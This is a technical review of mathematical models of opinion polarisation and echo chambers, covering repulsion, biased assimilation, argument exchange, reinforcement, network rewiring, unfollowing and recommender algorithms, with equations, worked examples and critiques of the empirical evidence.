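A model can turn a moderate population into two opposed camps only if its agents can move away from the opinions they hear, or past them to more extreme positions. Several rules allow this, and they imply quite different things about people.

### Repulsion

The most direct rule makes agents move away from opinions they find too distant. Jager and Amblard (2004), in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*, took theirs from social judgment theory. In this psychological theory, people accept positions close to their own, reject distant ones and remain uncommitted about those in between. The rule therefore has two thresholds. As Starnini and colleagues describe it, two agents whose opinions differ by at most ε move closer, as in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. If the difference exceeds a larger threshold θ,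 they move apart:

x_i becomes x_i + μ(x_i − x_j)

Between ε and θ, neither changes.

Suppose θ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, and two agents hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8. After one meeting they hold 0.14 and 0.86, and after two about 0.07 and 0.93. A third meeting would take them outside the 0-to-1 scale, so modellers cap opinions at the ends of the scale or weaken the repulsion near them.

Starnini and colleagues report that this model polarises most when ε is small and θ is only slightly larger. Few pairs then attract each other, and nearly all the rest repel. Other outcomes are possible when the gap between the thresholds is wide. With ε = 0.2 and θ = 0.6, for example, camps at 0, 0.5 and 1 can coexist, because the middle camp is too far from the others to attract them and too close to repel them.

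Cornacchia, Singer and Abbe (2020), in *Polarization in Attraction-Repulsion Models*, closed the gap by using a single threshold, τ. Two agents who differ by at most τ move closer. If they differ by more, the lower opinion x and the higher opinion y each cover a share μ of the remaining distance to their own end of the scale:

x becomes x − μx, and y becomes y + μ(1 − y)

The paper proves that only two outcomes can last in any finite population. Either everyone converges on one opinion, or every agent ends up at 0 or 1. In any other arrangement, at least two agents still change each other's opinions when they meet.

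That observation alone does not prove the result, because agents might keep moving forever without settling. This can happen under the paper's two-threshold rule, where agents at intermediate distances shift in the same direction and stay equally far apart. For the single threshold, the paper shows that some finite series of meetings always leads close to one of the two outcomes. If τ is below 1/2 and two agents are more than τ apart, they can meet repeatedly until they are near 0 and 1. Each remaining agent can then meet whichever of those two is further away, which pushes it to the opposite end. Random pairing eventually produces such a series, and a population that gets close enough to either outcome stays there.

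The proof does not show which outcome will occur. With only two agents, the first meeting determines the outcome, and if their initial opinions are drawn uniformly at random, they polarise with probability (1 − τ)², or one quarter at τ = 0.5. The larger the population, the more sharply the outcome depends on τ. When agents who attract each other halve their gap and μ = 1/2, numerical solutions for an infinite population switch from two equal camps to consensus as τ rises past about 0.526. Agents must therefore tolerate differences of more than half the scale to avoid a split, whereas under bounded confidence a bound of 0.3 is enough to produce one large cluster.

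However, repulsion requires large initial differences. If everyone starts between 0.4 and 0.6 and τ is above 0.2, no pair is far enough apart to repel, and the population comes to agree. It is also doubtful that people behave this way. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* reports two experiments that found no shift in opinion away from sources that were disliked or held distant views.

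### Biased assimilation

People can also become more extreme because they accept evidence that supports their views more readily than evidence against them, a habit known as biased assimilation. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed mixed evidence to people with opposing views. Each side accepted the evidence that supported its view, criticised the rest, and became more extreme.

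Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, built this habit into the DeGroot model. An opinion x_i between 0 and 1 is agent i's degree of support for one position, and 1 − x_i is its support for the opposite one. Let s_i be the weighted sum of the opinions agent i hears from others, and d_i the total weight of those others. Then

x_i(t+1) = [w_ii x_i + x_i^b s_i] / [w_ii + x_i^b s_i + (1 − x_i)^b (d_i − s_i)]

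with all opinions on the right taken at time t. The exponent b is the strength of the bias. At b = 0 the rule is plain averaging. With a larger b, an agent gives more weight to support for the side it already favours.

Suppose b = 2, and two agents with opinions of 0.6 and 0.4 each give equal weight to their own opinion and to a perfectly balanced source. They move to about 0.62 and 0.38, so the same evidence drives them apart. If the source stays balanced, they end at 1 and 0. A one-sided source can still win over most agents. If the source is at 0.2, only agents who start above 0.8 move towards 1.

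Dandekar and colleagues used the model to ask whether homophily alone can polarise a society. They measured disagreement by adding up w_ij(x_i − x_j)² over all ties, and called a process polarising if this sum ends higher than it began. By this definition, opinions can polarise without forming two large camps far apart. They proved that plain averaging never raises the sum when any two connected agents influence each other equally, however strongly agents prefer ties to similar others.

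The result depends partly on the measure, which counts only pairs with a tie. Suppose one agent holds 1 and four hold 0. If the first agent listens almost entirely to itself, and two of the others also listen almost entirely to it, the next round has three agents near 1 and two near 0. The sum of squared differences over all pairs, tied or not, rises from 4 to about 6. But such an increase cannot last if the network is connected and opinions settle, because averaging then ends in consensus.

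To see what bias adds, the authors considered two equal groups, or islands. Everyone on the first starts at the same opinion above 1/2, and everyone on the second starts equally far below it. Each agent has h times as many neighbours on its own island as on the other, with h above 1, and gives its own opinion no separate weight. Write R for the odds x/(1 − x) on the first island. The update then reduces to

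R becomes R^b × (hR + 1)/(h + R)

When the islands' opinions are close to 1/2, each step multiplies their distance from 1/2 by about b + (h − 1)/(h + 1), where b is the bias and h is the homophily. Without bias, this factor is always below 1, so the islands converge however strong the homophily is. When b exceeds 2/(h + 1), the factor is above 1 and the islands stay apart. The table shows what happens when h = 4 and the islands start at 0.6 and 0.4.

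| Strength of bias | Outcome | Example with h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| b below 2/(h + 1) | Consensus at 1/2 | b = 0.3: both islands at 0.5 |
| b between 2/(h + 1) and 1 | Lasting disagreement | b = 0.5: about 0.87 and 0.13 |
| b of 1 or more | Opposite extremes | b = 1: 1 and 0 |

In the middle case, the final opinions do not depend on how far apart the islands started. Islands that begin at 0.6 and 0.4 move apart, while those that begin at 0.95 and 0.05 move closer together. When b is 1, any excess of ties within the islands drives them to the extremes, and when b is above 1 the islands separate even if h = 1. In this setting, then, polarisation requires bias but not homophily. The theorem assumes that the islands start on opposite sides of the neutral point, so it does not explain how the two sides first arose.

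### Argument exchange

When two people agree for different reasons, sharing those reasons can strengthen both their views. Mäs and Flache (2013) based a model on this idea in *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*. Each agent holds a few arguments at a time, worth +1 if they favour a proposal and −1 if they oppose it, and the agent's opinion is the average of these values.

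At each step, a random agent chooses a partner and adopts one of the partner's arguments at random. If the argument is new to it, the agent forgets the one it has gone longest without hearing. Suppose two agents each have four arguments in favour and two against, so both hold an opinion of 1/3. Averaging their opinions would leave both at 1/3, but if one agent learns a new argument in favour from the other and forgets one against, its opinion moves to 2/3.

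Homophily affects how agents choose partners. Similarity falls from 1 for identical opinions to 0 for opposite extremes, and the chance of choosing a partner is proportional to similarity raised to some power. With an exponent of 3, an agent is 1/8 as likely to choose a partner half the scale away as one with the same opinion. With an exponent of 9, it is 1/512 as likely.

The model can produce polarisation from complete agreement. In one run with an exponent of 9, 100 agents all began exactly neutral, each with five random arguments for each side. Chance differences in which arguments they learned spread their opinions out, until they covered the scale fairly evenly after about 10,000 steps. Two peaks appeared by about 15,000 steps, and by 30,000 nearly all agents were at −1 or +1. Agents at opposite extremes have zero similarity and never meet, so a complete split is permanent.

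Strong homophily is essential here. Mäs and Flache simulated groups of 20 agents with evenly spread starting opinions, running the model 500 times at each whole-number homophily exponent from 0 to 8. No run ended in a complete split at exponents below 3, and only one did at 3, but splits became more common at higher exponents. When homophily is weaker, a split takes longer to form, which gives counterarguments time to cross between the two camps and spread. But biased judgment can replace homophily. Starnini and colleagues describe an extension by Banisch and Shamon in which agents are less likely to accept arguments far from their own opinion. If this bias is strong enough, the population polarises even when agents choose partners at random.

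Mäs and Flache also tested the mechanism on people at the University of Groningen. In groups of eight, participants gave their opinions, on a scale from −50 to +50, about where to build a leisure centre between two imaginary towns, A and B. Half of each group received two arguments for A and one for B, and the others received the reverse. Each person then had seven meetings by computer, first with the three others who had the same balance of arguments and then with the four who had the opposite balance. They did not know this order.

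The theories predict different results for this order of meetings. If people average opinions, the first three meetings should change little and the last four should bring the sides together. If distant opinions repel, the last four should drive the sides apart. Only the argument-exchange theory predicts that the sides will move apart during the first three meetings and converge afterwards.

The researchers ran 18 sessions but dropped the six in which more than one participant initially leaned towards the town with fewer arguments. That left 96 people, 32 in each of three conditions. The table gives the estimated change per meeting in the split between the sides, measured by the standard deviation of opinion distances between pairs. The t-values compare each estimate with its uncertainty, and those beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

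| What participants exchanged | First three meetings | Last four meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | −0.21 (t = −0.42) | −1.01 (t = −2.77) |
| Arguments only | +1.71 (t = 2.98) | −2.75 (t = −6.5) |
| Opinions and arguments | +1.91 (t = 2.15) | −2.74 (t = −4.17) |

The results match the argument model in both conditions with arguments, and show no repulsion in any condition. The support is modest, because each condition had only four groups and the early increase with arguments alone differed only narrowly from the change with opinions alone (t = 2.01). The design also favoured the argument model. Everyone on a side had received the same argument against that side's leaning, so people could learn new supporting arguments from their own side but no new opposing ones. Participants also did not learn who their partners were or which group they belonged to, so they had little reason to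 dislike anyone. Mäs and Flache accept that repulsion might occur where people know they are dealing with a rival group.

The experiment shows that like-minded people can make each other more extreme, but not that a whole population will split. According to the estimates in the table, the groups that exchanged arguments finished less divided than they began, because four meetings with the other side reduced the division by more than three meetings with their own side had increased it. The researchers also imposed the early separation, so the experiment did not test whether people would have separated by choice.

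### Reinforcement

Reinforcement produces a similar effect without tracking individual arguments. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, let opinions range over all numbers, with 0 as neutral. The sign of x_i is agent i's side, and its size is the strength of the agent's conviction. Opinions follow

dx_i/dt = −x_i + K Σ_j A_ij(t) tanh(αx_j)

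The first term makes opinions fade towards neutral when agents have no contact. In the second, A_ij(t) is 1 if agent i hears agent j at time t and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of social influence. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, which limits how strongly any one agent can influence another. The parameter α determines how quickly an agent's influence approaches that limit as its conviction grows. The authors interpret α as how controversial the topic is, since even moderate agents have a strong influence when α is high.

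An agent always receives a push towards the side of whoever it hears, even if the opinion it hears is milder than its own.

Contacts change at every step. Agent i becomes active with probability a_i, called its activity, and then contacts m others. Those agents hear its opinion, and it hears each of theirs with probability r. The chance that it contacts agent j is proportional to |x_i − x_j|^(−β), so a larger β means stronger homophily.

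The threshold for leaving neutrality follows from a short calculation. Contacts change much faster than opinions, so their averages can stand in for A_ij(t). In a population of N agents without homophily, agent j contacts agent i with probability ma_j/N. Agent i contacts j and hears back with probability rma_i/N. If ⟨a⟩ is the average activity, the two together average m(1 + r)⟨a⟩/N. Close to neutral, tanh(αx) is nearly αx, so the average opinion x̄ follows

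dx̄/dt = [αKm(1 + r)⟨a⟩ − 1] x̄

If the bracket is negative, the average returns to 0. If it is positive, any small lean grows. The change occurs at

α = 1/[(1 + r)Km⟨a⟩]

When every contact is mutual, r = 1 and this becomes 1/(2Km⟨a⟩), the form that Starnini and colleagues give.

The paper's simulations use K = 3, m = 10 and r = 0.5. Activities lie between 0.01 and 1, with a density proportional to a^(−2.1), so most agents are rarely active and the average activity is about 0.041. With these values, the threshold for α is about 0.54, or 0.41 if every contact is mutual. The simulations use values of α well above and well below the threshold, and start with 1,000 agents whose opinions are evenly spaced between −1 and 1.

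| Regime | α | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral consensus | 0.05 | 2 | All opinions fade to 0 |
| One-sided radicalisation | 3 | 0 | Everyone moves far to the same side |
| Polarisation | 3 | 3 | Two camps form on opposite sides |

The same approximation explains why, without homophily, all agents move to the same side. They all hear roughly the same mix of opinions, so the gap between any two of them shrinks while the average moves away from 0. If the starting opinions are evenly balanced, the side they move to is random.

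The agents settle at different opinions, however. Once convictions are strong, each agent that agent i hears from adds a push of almost K, so agent i's opinion settles at a magnitude of about Km(⟨a⟩ + ra_i). With these parameters, that is about 1.4 for the least active agents and 16 for one that is always active, both outside the initial range. The most active agents are the most extreme because they hear back from the most agents.

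Pushes from opposite sides cancel, so homophily helps two camps survive by making agents hear mostly from their own side. If a share p of the opinions an agent hears comes from its own camp, the net push is proportional to 2p − 1. At p = 1/2 there is no net push, and opinions fade. Even with strong homophily, random contacts eventually bring everyone to one side, but the average time this takes grows at least exponentially with β and soon becomes longer than any simulation can cover.

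### Attraction to the mirror image

In a more recent model, disagreement has a different effect. Campo, Motsch and Weber (2025), in *Doppelgänger Model*, wanted negative interactions that would not drive opinions to infinity, as simple repulsion can. When an agent reacts negatively to an opinion s, it receives a pull towards the mirror image, −s. The equation is

ds_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij s_j − ‖s‖ s_i

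where ‖s‖ is the root mean square of all opinions and keeps them within limits. The weight a_ij is positive or negative depending on how far apart the two opinions are, and the absolute values of each agent's weights add up to 1.

Like the reinforcement model, the equation has a fading term and a sum of pushes. If everyone holds the same opinion s and all weights are positive, it becomes ds/dt = s − |s|s, so opinions grow until they reach 1 or −1. The paper calls this extreme consensus. If all weights are negative, opinions shrink to 0. Polarisation occurs when nearby opinions have positive weights and distant ones have negative weights. Both camps then push an agent at 1 towards 1, so each camp helps to keep the other extreme. With these signs reversed, opinions keep oscillating.

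The paper proves that positive weights lead to consensus, but it shows the other regimes only in simulations with 100 agents. As with repulsion, polarisation requires enough initial disagreement, because opinions that all start close enough to have positive weights can only reach consensus.

### What the rules assume about people

All these rules can produce two extreme camps, so the final opinions alone do not identify the cause. The rules differ more clearly in what happens at a single meeting, which the table shows for an agent moderately in favour of a proposal.

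| Mechanism | After hearing the same opinion | After hearing a strong opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Repulsion | No change | More extreme, if the gap exceeds the threshold |
| Biased assimilation | More extreme | More moderate, or more extreme if the bias is strong |
| Argument exchange | More extreme, if it learns a new supporting argument | Usually more moderate |
| Reinforcement | A push away from neutral | A push towards neutral |
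| Mirror image | A push away from neutral | A push away from neutral, if the weight is negative |

In repulsion models, people want to differ from those they disagree with. Biased assimilation requires only that they judge evidence unfairly. The people in Mäs and Flache's model judge evidence fairly but are poorly informed, since each remembers only a few arguments and hears most new ones from similar people. In reinforcement models, people have no lasting preferences of their own, and their convictions fade without contact with others.

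More contact between camps should reduce polarisation if people exchange arguments or reinforce each other, but it could increase polarisation if they repel each other or are strongly biased. The mechanisms may also act in sequence. Mäs and Flache suggest that argument exchange could create differences in a population that initially agrees, and that repulsion could widen them once they are large enough.

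### Camps that line up across issues

Knowing someone's view on one issue often helps to predict their view on another. Political scientists call this issue alignment. Some models build this alignment in from the start. Starnini and colleagues describe one by Flache and Mäs in which issues align only if the agents' fixed demographic traits are already strongly correlated.

Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, instead extended the reinforcement model to topics that share arguments. Let u_i and v_i be agent i's opinions on two topics, and let c measure their overlap, from 0 for unrelated topics to nearly 1 for almost identical ones. Then

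du_i/dt = −u_i + K Σ_j A_ij(t) tanh(α[u_j + cv_j])

dv_i/dt = −v_i + K Σ_j A_ij(t) tanh(α[v_j + cu_j])

An agent who strongly supports one proposal now also pushes others towards supporting the related one. Close to neutral, the overlap strengthens the push on u + v by a factor of 1 + c and weakens the push on u − v by a factor of 1 − c. Matching opinions therefore grow first, and the threshold becomes

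α = 1/[2Km⟨a⟩(1 + c)]

In simulations with strong homophily, the outcome depended on how controversial the topics were (α) and how much they overlapped (c). At α = 0.05, opinions on both topics faded to neutral. At α = 3, the result varied with overlap. When c was 0, four groups formed, one for each combination of views, and the correlation between opinions on the two topics was 0.024. When c was about 0.71, two groups remained, one in favour of both proposals and one against both, and the correlation was close to 1.

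Baumann and colleagues conclude that opinions are more likely to align on more controversial topics. This holds near the threshold, where even a very small overlap between topics can be enough to align them. Well above the threshold, the equations suggest that more controversy makes alignment less likely. A camp that supports one proposal and opposes the other reinforces its own views through the term tanh(αx(1 − c)), where α is how controversial the topics are, x is the strength of the camp's opinions and c is the overlap. If α is large enough, this term is close to its maximum even when 1 − c is small, so camps with mixed views can survive.

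The overlap is also an assumption, since the modeller decides that support for one proposal counts as support for the other. But alignment can spread to topics with no direct overlap. The paper's simulation included two unrelated topics and a third that overlapped with both, and opinions on all three became almost perfectly correlated. A survey covering only the first two topics would show the correlation between them but not its cause.

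## How do echo chambers form when people can change whom they hear?

In models of bounded confidence or repulsion, agents may ignore or reject an opinion, but they keep meeting the agent who holds it. People can also unfollow an account or drop an acquaintance. When they do this because they disagree, their opinions change the network, which in turn influences their opinions. Models with this feedback are called adaptive or coevolutionary.

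### Copying and rewiring

The simplest model in which agents can change whom they hear starts from the voter model, which the mathematicians Richard Holley and Thomas Liggett published in 1975. In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions, and at each step a random agent copies a random neighbour. On a finite connected network, chance always brings all agents to the same opinion eventually, and they stay there because they have no other opinion to copy. If all agents have the same number of ties, an opinion that starts with 30 per cent of the agents has a 30 per cent chance of winning, because either of two disagreeing neighbours is equally likely to copy the other.

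Vazquez, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2007), in *Generic absorbing transition in coevolution dynamics*, studied the adaptive voter model, in which agents can respond to disagreement by changing their ties as well as their opinions. At each step, a random agent compares its opinion with that of a random neighbour. If they agree, nothing changes. If they disagree, then with probability p the agent drops the tie and forms a new one to a random agent who shares its opinion. Otherwise it copies the neighbour's opinion.

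The outcome depends on whether disagreements multiply faster than rewiring removes them. Suppose every agent has about k ties and nearly all ties join agents who agree. An agent with a single disagreeing tie has k − 1 agreeing ones. If it copies its one opponent, that disagreement ends, but it now disagrees with its k − 1 other neighbours, so the number of disagreeing ties rises by k − 2. If it rewires, the number falls by 1. Disagreement therefore spreads when

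(1 − p)(k − 2) > p, or p < (k − 2)/(k − 1)

Below this critical value, a very large population always keeps enough ties between disagreeing agents to hold the network together. In a finite population, chance eventually produces consensus, after a time proportional to the number of agents. Above the critical value, the ties between disagreeing agents run out before the population reaches consensus. The network then splits into two components of about equal size with opposite opinions, and this happens quickly even in a large population.

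With k = 4 the formula gives a critical value of two thirds. In simulations with 250 to 4,000 agents, however, the network broke apart when agents settled only about 0.38 of their disagreements by rewiring. The formula assumes that disagreeing ties are spread evenly over the network, and Vazquez and colleagues attribute the gap to correlations that rewiring creates. If disagreeing ties bunch around the same agents, copying settles several at once. For example, an agent who disagrees with two of its four neighbours leaves the total number of disagreeing ties unchanged when it switches sides. By the same calculation, a threshold of 0.38 corresponds to about 1.7 disagreeing ties for the typical agent who copies, compared with one for a threshold of two thirds.

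Holme and Newman's earlier model, in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, allows many opinions. They had in mind something like religious belief, and started with one opinion for every ten agents. At each step, a random agent either moves one of its ties to someone who shares its opinion (with probability φ) or copies a neighbour's opinion. Opinions stop changing once no tie joins agents who disagree.

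If agents only rewire (φ = 1), nobody changes opinion, and the final groups are the original holders of each opinion, about ten agents each. If they only copy (φ = 0), the groups are the connected parts of the starting network. With four ties per agent on average, one of those parts contains about 98 per cent of the population. A sharp transition occurs between these extremes, at φ ≈ 0.458 for four ties per agent. Below it, one opinion takes over a large part of the population, and above it there are only small groups. Holme and Newman call every final state a "consensus state", meaning that agents agree within each connected part of the network. At high φ, opinion is as fragmented as it was at the start, and the groups are now completely segregated.

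Noise changes the results, as it does under bounded confidence. Diakonova, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2014), in *Noise in Coevolving Networks*, found that the adaptive voter model no longer has its transition if all agents sometimes change opinion at random. With slow rewiring, a finite population then tends to lean heavily towards one opinion or the other, and with fast rewiring the groups keep breaking up and re-forming. If only some agents change opinion at random, the transition remains, but a fraction of the population ends up with no ties.

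### Rewiring with a confidence bound

In the voter model, agents can copy any neighbour, however different their opinions. *Consensus formation on adaptive networks* (Kozma and Barrat, 2007) combines rewiring with the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule and its confidence bound ε. At each step, the model picks a random agent and one of its neighbours. With probability w, the agent replaces the neighbour with a randomly chosen stranger if their opinions differ by more than ε. With probability 1 − w, both agents move to the midpoint of their opinions if these are within ε. The stranger is chosen without regard to opinion, so the agent may later replace the new tie too.

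On a fixed random network with ten ties per agent, one large camp forms when ε is above about 0.256. Between about 0.05 and 0.256, two or more large camps form, along with many tiny groups whose number grows with the population. Below about 0.05, no large camps form.

The more often agents rewire, the wider the bound ε must be for them to form a single large camp. But rewiring also almost eliminates the tiny groups, and large camps form even when ε is very small.

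The tiny groups disappear because rewiring lets agents who start out isolated find others with similar opinions. With ε = 0.02 and ten ties, an agent starts with an average of only 0.4 neighbours whose opinions are close enough to influence it. On a fixed network, many agents therefore never find anyone to interact with, although plenty of agents elsewhere share their views. An agent that can rewire keeps trying strangers, about one in 25 of whom has a close enough opinion, so it eventually finds a partner and joins a larger group.

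Rewiring makes full agreement harder because it removes ties that would later help the camps merge. On a fixed network, two camps that are slightly too far apart can still merge if a few agents in between draw them closer. The ties between the camps carry no influence at first, but they remain in place, so as soon as the camps come within ε of each other, all of them start to carry influence and the gap closes quickly. Agents who can rewire will have replaced most of these ties by then. The camps then either merge very slowly through the few agents who still have contacts on both sides, or separate for good when those agents lose those contacts.

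### Posting, reposting and unfollowing

Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, built a model closer to a social media platform. Opinions run from −1 to 1, ties run from follower to followed, and influence travels through messages. Each agent has a screen with the ten most recent messages from the accounts it follows. At each step, one random agent does the following:

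1. It moves towards the average of the messages on its screen that lie within ε of its opinion, covering a share μ of the distance.
2. It reposts one of those messages or, with a fixed probability, writes a new one that states its own opinion.
3. With probability q, it picks a message further away than ε, unfollows whoever posted or reposted it, and follows someone else.

Suppose an agent with opinion 0.1 sees messages at 0.3, 0.4 and −0.6, with ε = 0.4 and μ = 0.5. The first two are within ε of its opinion and average 0.35, so the agent moves halfway to that average, to 0.225. It may then repost one of those two messages, and it may unfollow the account that shared the message at −0.6, even if that account was only reposting someone else. Reposts also let an agent influence people who do not follow it, and the author of a message never changes its opinion in return.

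The main simulations have 100 agents and 400 ties, with ε = 0.4, equivalent to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The messages on agents' screens become less varied, opinions gather into two groups on average, and the network splits between these groups until no ties connect them. Fragmentation is a better term here than polarisation, the term Sasahara and colleagues use, because the groups need not be near the ends of the scale.

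To separate the effects of influence and unfollowing, they switched each off in turn. With only influence, opinions could still split after a long time, but the network did not change. With only unfollowing, no agent changed opinion, and like-minded agents slowly sorted themselves into separate groups. With both, echo chambers formed far sooner. Influence reduces the number of different opinions an agent must sort through, and unfollowing removes messages that might have kept the groups in touch.

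The final groups were similar whether an agent's new contact was a random stranger, the original poster of a reposted message, or a recommended account that had recently posted something within ε. Recommendations more than doubled the speed at which the groups formed, and following original posters doubled the number of closed triads, in which an agent can receive the same message both directly and through an intermediary. Selective unfollowing was enough to produce the echo chambers even when agents picked new contacts at random.

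The comparison with real data is less informative than it looks, because the researchers stopped the simulation when its segregation matched that of the data. The data came from a network of 18,470 Twitter users who had retweeted each other on US politics before the 2010 midterm elections, and who were known to form a conservative and a progressive camp. The researchers took some parameters from earlier measurements and searched for values of μ and ε that fitted, choosing μ = 0.015 and ε = 0.65. If the simulation had kept running, it would have separated the camps completely, but the real camps were not completely separate.

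The match in segregation is therefore not a prediction. At that point the simulated network also had about the same share of closed triads as the Twitter network, and opinions differed little within camps and a lot between them, as on Twitter. These two matches are better evidence, although the second would be expected in any network with two opposed camps. In the real network, some users had far more ties than others, and random rewiring did not reproduce this. The comparison shows that unfollowing could have produced such a network, but so could many other processes.

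### When agents exchange reasons as well

In these models an opinion is just a number or label, with no beliefs to support it. *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (Kataoka, Euzenat and Hasebe, 2026) added beliefs to a model based on Sasahara's. For example, an agent's opinion might be how much it favours a new tram line, from 0 to 1, and its belief might be that trams reduce traffic jams, written as a logical formula. Three yes-or-no statements, about trams, traffic and taxes, give eight possible states of the world. The distance between two agents' beliefs is the number of states that only one of them considers possible.

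An agent listens only to neighbours who are close enough in both opinion and belief, and may replace a neighbour who is not. In one version of the model, opinions and beliefs change separately. In another, agents also keep the two coherent, using a shared ranking of how desirable each state of the world is. Someone who comes to believe that trams raise taxes would then favour trams a little less, and someone who loses enthusiasm for trams would adjust their beliefs to fit.

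A group counts as an echo chamber only if its members can all reach each other through chains of influence, at least half of their ties stay inside the group, and they agree almost exactly. Their differences must never have grown from one step to the next since the group formed. The table gives the average number of such groups at the end of a run with 100 agents, and the share of all agents in them.

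| What agents exchange | Opinion echo chambers | Belief echo chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | 1.71 (97.2%) | – |
| Beliefs only | – | 1.91 (70.9%) |
| Both, separately | 2.59 (85.7%) | 2.41 (67.0%) |
| Both, kept coherent | 1.97 (19.3%) | 2.85 (69.5%) |

These are corrected figures from November 2026. The researchers had found a mistake in the code for checking whether differences had grown, and it affected every count in their original paper. All but one of their six hypotheses still held. The exception was the hypothesis that coherence increases the number of opinion echo chambers. In 1,400 matched pairs of runs, coherence reduced that number in 898 pairs and raised it in 254. It raised the number of belief echo chambers in 660 pairs and reduced it in 363.

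Exchanging beliefs as well as opinions produces more echo chambers, apparently mainly because neighbours must then be close enough on both, which has much the same effect as a narrower confidence bound. The low share of agents in opinion echo chambers under coherence is harder to interpret, but it may partly reflect the strict definition. An agent who adjusts its opinion to its beliefs can briefly move away from the rest of its group, and a single such step disqualifies the group even if everyone later agrees.

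### Feeds and recommenders

Agents may also lose touch with other views because a platform chooses what they see. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, represented this with a change to the pairwise bounded-confidence model. Everyone can still meet everyone, but once the first agent i has been drawn, the probability that it meets agent j is proportional to

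|x_i − x_j|^(−γ)

With γ = 0, all partners are equally likely to be chosen. With γ = 1, an agent 0.1 away is three times as likely to be chosen as one 0.3 away. Baumann and colleagues' reinforcement model uses the same formula for homophily, so the formula could describe either a platform's choice of partners or a user's own.

In simulations with 500 agents, a stronger bias produced more camps. At ε = 0.32, the population formed one large camp without bias, but almost always two at γ = 1.6. At ε = 0.2, the average number of camps rose from two towards three. These clusters are again moderately far apart, so the title of the published version, *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (2019), is more accurate than the earlier one.

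The bias also made opinions settle more slowly. At ε = 0.4, the number of meetings needed grew roughly like exp(γ^3.4), so it was about fifty times larger at γ = 1.5 than without bias. This happens because once a few agents nearly agree, they choose each other almost every time. The simulation treats any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001, so even at γ = 1 an agent is 3,000 times as likely to meet a given member of its own cluster as someone 0.3 away. Even with ε = 1, when everyone can influence everyone and consensus is certain in the end, separate clusters coexisted for a long time.

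A link recommender suggests whom to follow, unlike a feed, which selects messages. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, compared four link recommenders on artificial networks of 400 agents. Three use only the network's structure. One of these looks for overlapping contacts (the Jaccard index), and the other two follow random walks that start from the user (Personalized PageRank, and SALSA, which Twitter used). The fourth recommender suggests people with similar opinions. Whenever an agent accepts a suggestion, it drops an existing tie at random. Opinions change by bounded confidence in one set of runs. In a second set, they change by a model in which agents share the results of experiments on a question that has a true answer.

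The recommenders' effect depended heavily on the starting network. The researchers varied how separate its communities were and how likely an agent was to hold its community's opinion instead of a random one. All four recommenders strengthened echo chambers when most agents shared their community's opinion but many ties still crossed between communities. In that situation, a friend of a friend probably agrees with an agent, and the agent still has ties to those who disagree, which it can lose. If agents did not initially resemble their neighbours, the network-based recommenders had little similarity to build on. If the communities were already separate, the effect was negligible or even reversed, because PageRank and SALSA sometimes suggested people from other communities.

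How agents chose which tie to drop made a larger difference. Under bounded confidence, the table shows how much PageRank changed the correlation between agents' opinions and the average opinion of those they follow, compared with a network in which agents keep all their ties.

| Starting network | Drops a random tie | More likely to drop ties to distant opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% share community opinion, many ties between communities | −0.03 | +0.64 |
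| 20% share community opinion, few ties between communities | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| 80% share community opinion, many ties between communities | +0.08 | +0.76 |
| 80% share community opinion, few ties between communities | 0.00 | +0.08 |

Both columns use the same recommender, so unfollowing accounts for the difference between them. This agrees with what Sasahara and colleagues found when they varied how new contacts were chosen. Recommenders may still contribute to separation. A second measure is based on how rarely a random walk along the ties crosses from one half of the opinion scale to the other. By this measure, PageRank increased separation by 0.13 in the first network in the table, even though the correlation had fallen slightly.

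Exposing agents to opposing views can fail to make their opinions more moderate. Currin, Vallejo Vera and Khaledi-Nasab (2021), in *Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge*, tested this in the reinforcement model, with settings that produce two extreme camps. They first made agents sometimes prefer partners with opposing views. In many runs the whole population moved to one extreme, and in others the camps moved further apart. Mixing the two sides removes the homophily that keeps two camps stable, but not the reinforcement that drives opinions away from neutral.

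They then added a separate push to each agent's opinion:

D√n (average of n random opinions − average of all opinions)

D is the strength of the push, and n was usually 30. When every agent received the same sample, the whole population swung one way or the other. When each agent received its own, opinions gathered around neutral at D = 3. At D = 5 they spread out again, and more agents held extreme views.

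What Currin and colleagues describe as showing people a random selection of opinions is mathematically closer to adding noise. The average of n random opinions typically differs from the population average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The factor √n cancels this, so the sample size made almost no difference. The push also doesn't depend on the agent's own opinion, so an extreme agent whose sample matches the population average receives no push, and one with an unusual sample may become more extreme. The researchers got a similar result from purely random numbers. The simulations therefore support adding independent disturbances to each agent's opinion, which is not quite the same as supporting balanced feeds.

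### Why the same feed can have opposite effects

A feed determines which opinions an agent encounters, and the influence rule determines how the agent responds to them. Suppose there are two equally large camps, with opinions at 0.2 and 0.8, and a platform can show agents either their own camp's opinions or a balanced mixture of both.

| Influence rule | Own camp only | Balanced mixture |
|---|---|---|
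| Averaging | Camps stay at 0.2 and 0.8 | Camps meet at 0.5 |
| Bounded confidence, ε = 0.3 | Camps stay where they are | Camps stay where they are |
| Repulsion beyond 0.5 | Camps stay where they are | Camps move to 0 and 1 |
| Strong reinforcement, neutral at 0.5 | Camps move to opposite extremes | Opinions fade towards 0.5, though a slight imbalance can carry everyone to one extreme |

Starnini and colleagues review a wider set of models and find that personalised feeds tend to increase polarisation, but that the result depends on the combination of the algorithm and the rule for opinion change.

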